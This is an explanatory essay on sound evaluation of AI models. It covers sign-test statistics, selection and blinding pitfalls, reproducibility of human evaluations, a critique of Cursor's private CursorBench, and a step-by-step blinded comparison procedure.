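An evaluation is informal if it has no fixed procedure, and unpublished if outsiders can't see the procedure. Willison published an account of his weekend with Claude Opus 4.5, but the test was informal because he hadn't decided in advance which tasks would count or what would make one model better. Cursor's private benchmark, CursorBench, has fixed tasks and a scoring method, but outsiders can see very little of either. Much vibe-testing is both informal and unpublished, but Itzhak and colleagues turned it into a fixed procedure and released their code.

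A team can repair an informal evaluation on its own by writing down the procedure before running it. An unpublished evaluation may already be sound, but outsiders can't tell unless its owner discloses something about it or lets one of them check it.

### Fourteen wins out of twenty

Suppose a team compares a new model with its current one on 20 tasks, and the new model gives the better answer on 14. The sign test gives the probability that two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided. If each model is equally likely to win any task, the chance of exactly k wins in 20 is C(20, k) / 2^20. Adding the chances for 14 to 20 wins gives 5.8%. An equally lopsided result for the current model would count too, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.12. With 15 wins it is 0.04, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

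Fourteen wins don't show that the models are equal either, because 20 tasks are too few to detect most real differences. A model that truly wins 60% of the time would reach 15 wins in only 13% of such tests, and one that wins 70% of the time would do so in 42%. The team needs about 50 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 70% win rate, and about 200 for the same chance of detecting a 60% win rate. Asking more people to judge the same 20 tasks makes each verdict more reliable but can't show that the result holds for other tasks.

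Trying several models makes a lucky result more likely. A new model that is no better than the current one has a 2.1% chance of 15 or more wins. If the team tries five such models, the chance that at least one reaches 15 is 1 − (1 − 0.021)^5, or about 10%. This assumes the five trials are independent, but they share tasks and an opponent, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower. Companies that test many private versions on a public leaderboard benefit from luck in the same way.

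The team could require 16 wins instead, which lowers the chance to about 3%. Or it could test the winner again on 20 new tasks, where an equally good model has only a 2% chance of winning 15 or more. In either case it should report all five trials, because a colleague who hears only about the winner will read the p-value of 0.04 as if it came from a single trial.

Extending a test until it gives a clear answer has a similar effect. Suppose the team declares a winner after 20 tasks if either model has at least 15 wins, and otherwise continues to 40 tasks and requires at least 27. With either check alone, the team would wrongly declare a winner about 4% of the time, but with both it would do so about 7% of the time. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of tasks beforehand.

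### Choosing tasks and criteria after seeing the answers

After a new model wins on 14 of 20 tasks, somebody may notice that two of the six losses came from odd tasks, perhaps one with an ambiguous prompt and one that needed an unusual set-up. If the team drops both, the new model has 14 wins in 18 and the p-value falls from 0.12 to 0.03. Both objections may be fair, but nobody checked the 14 wins for ambiguous prompts.

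The team can prevent this by writing down a selection rule before any model runs. The rule might take the last 20 bugs the team fixed, whatever they were. Some tasks will still turn out to be broken. Somebody who doesn't know the results should decide which to remove, and wins should be checked as carefully as losses.

Criteria can shift in the same way. Suppose a team compares two equal models on correctness, clarity and brevity, and the three are unrelated. There is a 12% chance that one of the models will reach 15 wins on at least one criterion, and the team can then persuade itself that it cared about that criterion all along.

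Published studies can also draw different conclusions from similar results. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes four attempts to reproduce the same paper's automatic scores. All four found similarly large deviations from the original, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. The organisers had not specified how to draw conclusions from the results.

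People learn what they want by looking at answers, so a team needs some room to change its criteria. It can develop them on a few practice tasks and then apply them unchanged to new ones. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* recommends a small, representative set of inputs, with a written list of the properties a good answer should have. It also suggests that a company's senior staff review a sample of past human ratings together, about half positive and half negative, and predicts that they will disagree with one another and with the original raters. It is better to discover these disagreements before the comparison.

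### Raters who know the names

A rater who expects the new model to be better needs only a slight bias to produce 14 wins in 20 tasks. Suppose two equal models split 12 of the tasks evenly, and their answers to the other eight are too close to call. If the rater knows which model wrote each answer and favors the new model in all eight close cases, it wins 6 + 8 = 14. More tasks don't help, because the same bias would produce 140 wins in 200, which looks overwhelming.

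The remedy is to hide the models' names and put the answers in random order. Raters may still recognise a model by its style, such as long comments or frequent bullet points. The team can check by asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has partly failed, and the team should say so in the report.

Blinding is harder when an engineer works with an agent for hours, because the agent's speed and manner may reveal which one it is. A team can still have the finished code judged by people who don't know which agent helped write it.

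### Failures that drop out of the count

Some attempts produce nothing to judge because the model crashes, refuses or runs out of time. Leaving them out can change a result considerably. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* describes one set of repeated runs covering 120 original scores. Sixty of the new scores were the same, 12 were better, 22 were worse, and 26 runs failed. The share of matching scores is 50% with the failed runs included and 64% without them.

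The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor's research team, discloses how it scored refused tasks. When Cursor ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex. Cursor scored these as zero and said so in a note beneath the table. Readers who never work on such tasks might prefer to exclude them, and can use the note to estimate how much the scores would change.

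A user would experience a refusal or a crash, so either should normally count as a loss. If the network fails, rerunning both models is fairer. The team should settle these rules beforehand, along with what to do when both models fail.

### Can other people repeat a human evaluation?

Researchers who study generated language have long relied on human ratings, and Anya Belz led a project in which many laboratories set out to repeat published studies that used them. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) describes the start of this work. Only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. When the researchers looked closely at the experiments they had selected, they found that all but one had flaws that made it questionable whether repeating the experiment would be meaningful.

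They had planned to repeat each experiment as originally run, but had to standardise the experiments first and then have each one repeated twice. This allows a comparison of two laboratories that follow the same instructions, even when the original result is doubtful.

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes published experiments in which researchers loaded the wrong system's outputs, excluded participants without a prior rule, or reported numbers that didn't match their data. Other researchers at least had a chance to question these experiments. An evaluation that never leaves a company may contain the same mistakes, and fewer people can notice them.

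Other researchers could not readily check the evaluations outside the 13%, but the conclusions of those evaluations may still be right. Repeats of well-documented experiments have gone better. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report from Belz's project, supports the main conclusions of an earlier comparison of explanations for fact-checking verdicts. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), researchers repeated a test of a program that detects translation errors, with help from the people who ran the original test. They broadly confirmed its conclusions, but some of the ratings differed significantly from the originals. They also had trouble recreating the exact set-up, although the documentation was good.

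### What Cursor disclosed

Companies also cite their own private evaluations when they launch products. Cursor has used CursorBench to promote models it trained itself, and Anthropic quoted a CursorBench score in its customer story about Claude Fable 5.

When Cursor launched its model Composer in October 2025, it at first disclosed little about its evaluation. It sorted rival models into classes such as "Fast Frontier" and showed only the best result in each class, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). On the discussion site Hacker News, where leerob (2025) posted the announcement as *Composer*, one reader objected that merging the scores hid how each rival had done, and that Cursor would not release the benchmark.

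In March 2026 Cursor explained where the tasks come from. When one of its engineers adds agent-written code to a project, a tool called Cursor Blame links the code to the original request. The request becomes the task, and the engineer's finished change becomes the reference answer. The median reference answer changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks.

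By November 2026 Cursor also had a public leaderboard for version 4.0 with 81 entries, each a model at a particular effort setting. Together with the technical report and the March explanation, it gives outsiders a partial view:

| | Disclosed | Missing from the technical report and the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Their source, typical size and two examples | How many there are, and the rule for selecting them |
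| Runs | Cursor's own agent runs every model, over several passes | The number of passes |
| Scoring | An AI agent grades the work and can accept different solutions | The grader's instructions, and how often it agrees with people |
| Results | Score, cost, tokens and steps for each setting | Error bars |
| Versions | A list of changes | How many tasks two versions share |

The missing number of tasks matters most when scores are close. If a model solves about 60% of the tasks, its score has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 tasks and about 1.5 points with 1,000. The leaderboard warns that small differences "may not be statistically meaningful", but without the number of tasks, readers can't work out which differences are that small. The version matters too, and Anthropic's story doesn't mention which one Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scores only 51.8%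 on version 4.0 at the same effort setting.

The two examples are useful because outsiders can examine them. In one, an engineer has noticed chat responses that repeat longer and longer versions of the same opening words, and asks how common this is in 954 files. The reference program looks for at least three growing pieces of text, a threshold the request doesn't mention. A model that used a different threshold could get a different total, and the technical report doesn't explain how the grader would treat it.

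The other example is a faulty retry loop in a program that scores the work of AI models, so both tasks come from building AI products. Two examples can't represent the whole set, but a bank's programmers might wonder how much of CursorBench resembles their own work.

Cursor's main evidence that CursorBench is useful is a comparison of models' scores with measurements of how developers fared with the same models in its product. CursorBench's rankings matched these measurements better than public benchmarks' rankings did. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, considers the chart of this comparison the most important in Cursor's explanation, because it tests whether the benchmark predicts anything that users notice. Heloir Yan goes too far in suggesting that no other team has published such evidence, since Zhong and colleagues compared test results with LMArena's votes.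 Outsiders can't repeat Cursor's comparison, because the tasks and customer data are private.

### A judge that sells some of the models

Cursor was already selling its own Composer models when Anthropic called it an unusually neutral judge, and its stake has since grown. It trained Grok 4.5 and later Grok models jointly with SpaceXAI, and has announced that it is now part of SpaceX. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

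The leaderboard shows no sign of crude favouritism. Grok 4.7's best entry is in 20th place and Composer 2.5 is in 73rd. In the technical report, GPT-5.4 also scored higher (63.9%) than Cursor's own Composer 2 (61.3%).

Cursor's models could still have less obvious advantages. Cursor trained Composer 2 with nearly the same tools that CursorBench uses, while rival models have to work in a scaffold they may not have been trained for. CursorBench is therefore a poor guide for anyone planning to use another scaffold.

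The choice of settings can also change who wins. Cursor's *Composer*, a product page, gives these scores on version 3.1:

| Model | Default setting | Highest setting shown |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 64.3% |

Composer 2.5 ranks first of three models at the default settings and last at the highest settings. Cursor published both sets of scores, so readers can choose the relevant one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 also came third, behind the same two models, on several independent benchmarks.

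Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* is less helpful because it compares Grok 4.7 at extra-high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort, a gap of 5.9 points. On the leaderboard, the gap is 3.5 points when both run at high effort. The page labels the settings correctly, but readers have to look up the like-for-like figure themselves.

Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench results, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing is not an independent check.

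### Do private tasks stay private?

The best argument for keeping an evaluation unpublished is that developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* argues that leaks and narrow tasks have made public scores less informative, and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% on it and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the two were further apart on more varied tasks. The report describes CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination".

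Cursor later contaminated its own benchmark, CursorBench. The company disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model's training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. Many CursorBench tasks come from that code, so the copy may have contained some of the reference answers. Cursor acknowledged that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size, left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. This was the right response, but outsiders know about the mistake only because Cursor disclosed it.

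Testing models on rivals' servers can also leak the tasks, so the evaluator must rely on a contract or trust to keep the tasks out of later training data.

Even without a leak, a private benchmark becomes less reliable when its owner uses it to develop models. Cursor retrains Composer on its customers' interactions and can release a new version several times a day. It first runs each version on CursorBench and other tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse. This check favors lucky scores less than releasing only the highest scorer would, but over hundreds of versions the models may still come to fit the benchmark. Cursor helps to limit this by replacing tasks every two or three months, but a separate set of tasks that nobody consults during development would help more.

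Keeping a benchmark private also hides its faulty tasks. OpenAI and independent auditors found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because anyone could read its public part. CursorBench may contain fewer broken tasks, but outsiders cannot find them.

### What a company can publish without its tasks

Most of the information that readers need would not help a developer train for the test. A company could publish:

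- the number of tasks, the rule for selecting them and the number it removed afterwards, with reasons;
- the number of human raters, how it recruited them, whether they knew the models' names and how often they agreed;
- the full instructions to raters or to an AI grader, and how often the grader agrees with people on a sample;
- every model and setting it tried, with wins, ties and failures as well as the final score;
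- an interval around each score, and around the difference between the models it compares.

Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* is an existing template for recording the details of a human evaluation. Companies can also describe their set of tasks as a whole. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues published example prompts, the distribution of prompt lengths and the mix of programming languages.

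A company can also prove that it didn't change the tasks after seeing the results. Before the test, it publishes a hash of the task files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Changing even one character would produce a different hash. The hash doesn't reveal the tasks, but an auditor who later receives the files can recalculate it and compare the two.

Some claims can still be checked only if an outsider sees the tasks. An auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, draw a random sample, check the grading and rerun a few models, including a competitor's. Even a small sample is useful. If 5 of 50 tasks are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is about 4% to 21%. If none of the 50 is faulty, the true share is probably below 6%. The company would have to agree beforehand that the auditor may publish any result, since otherwise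 only favourable audits would appear.

When a company replaces tasks in its test, it can publish the old ones, unless the code is confidential. Outsiders could then look for faults in them without spoiling the current test. However, they could check only the retired tasks, and the replacements may have new faults.

### A small blinded comparison

A team deciding whether to change models can avoid most of these faults with about two days of work. It needs two engineers to act as judges and a separate organiser who doesn't judge.

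1. **Write down the decision.** The team records which two models it is comparing and one main question, such as "Which of these changes would you rather merge?" It also decides what counts as a tie and what result would justify switching.
2. **Select tasks by a rule.** The organiser takes the last 45 finished tasks that fit a simple description, such as bugs that took between half an hour and half a day. Five are for practice and 40 are for the test. For each one, the organiser restores the code to its state before the work began and removes any trace of the fix.
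3. **Run both models in the same way.** Each model gets one attempt per task, with the same request, scaffold and time limit. The organiser keeps a record of every crash and refusal.
4. **Hide the names.** The organiser removes signatures and other references to the models and runs the same formatting program on all the code. A coin toss for each task determines which answer comes first. The organiser keeps the key.
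5. **Practise.** The engineers judge the five practice pairs, discuss their disagreements and revise the written criteria. After that, the criteria stay fixed.
6. **Judge separately.** Each engineer examines all 40 pairs without discussing them, and may run the code and the tests. They record a choice or a tie, and guess which model wrote each answer. If they choose different models, or both call it a tie, the task is a tie. If one picks a model and the other has no preference, that model wins.
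7. **Count, then reveal.** Once both engineers have handed in their choices, the organiser opens the key and counts wins, ties and failures.

If there are no ties, a model must win 27 of 40 comparisons for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The sign test leaves ties out, so with six ties the model must win 24 of the remaining 34. With 40 comparisons and no ties, the test has about a 70% chance of detecting a model that truly wins 70% of the time, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one that wins 60%.

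The developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair of short programs. At that rate, 80 judgements would take a little over 10 hours, or about five hours per engineer. Larger code changes would take longer. A team with less time can use fewer tasks, but it should expect to detect only large differences.

Suppose the new model wins 22 tasks, loses 12 and ties on 6. It won 65% of the decided tasks, but the p-value is about 0.12 and the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 48% to 78%. If the new model is cheaper, the team could reasonably switch, since the new model is unlikely to be much worse. If switching would take weeks, the team could wait, or test another 40 tasks and decide beforehand to judge those results separately from the first 40.
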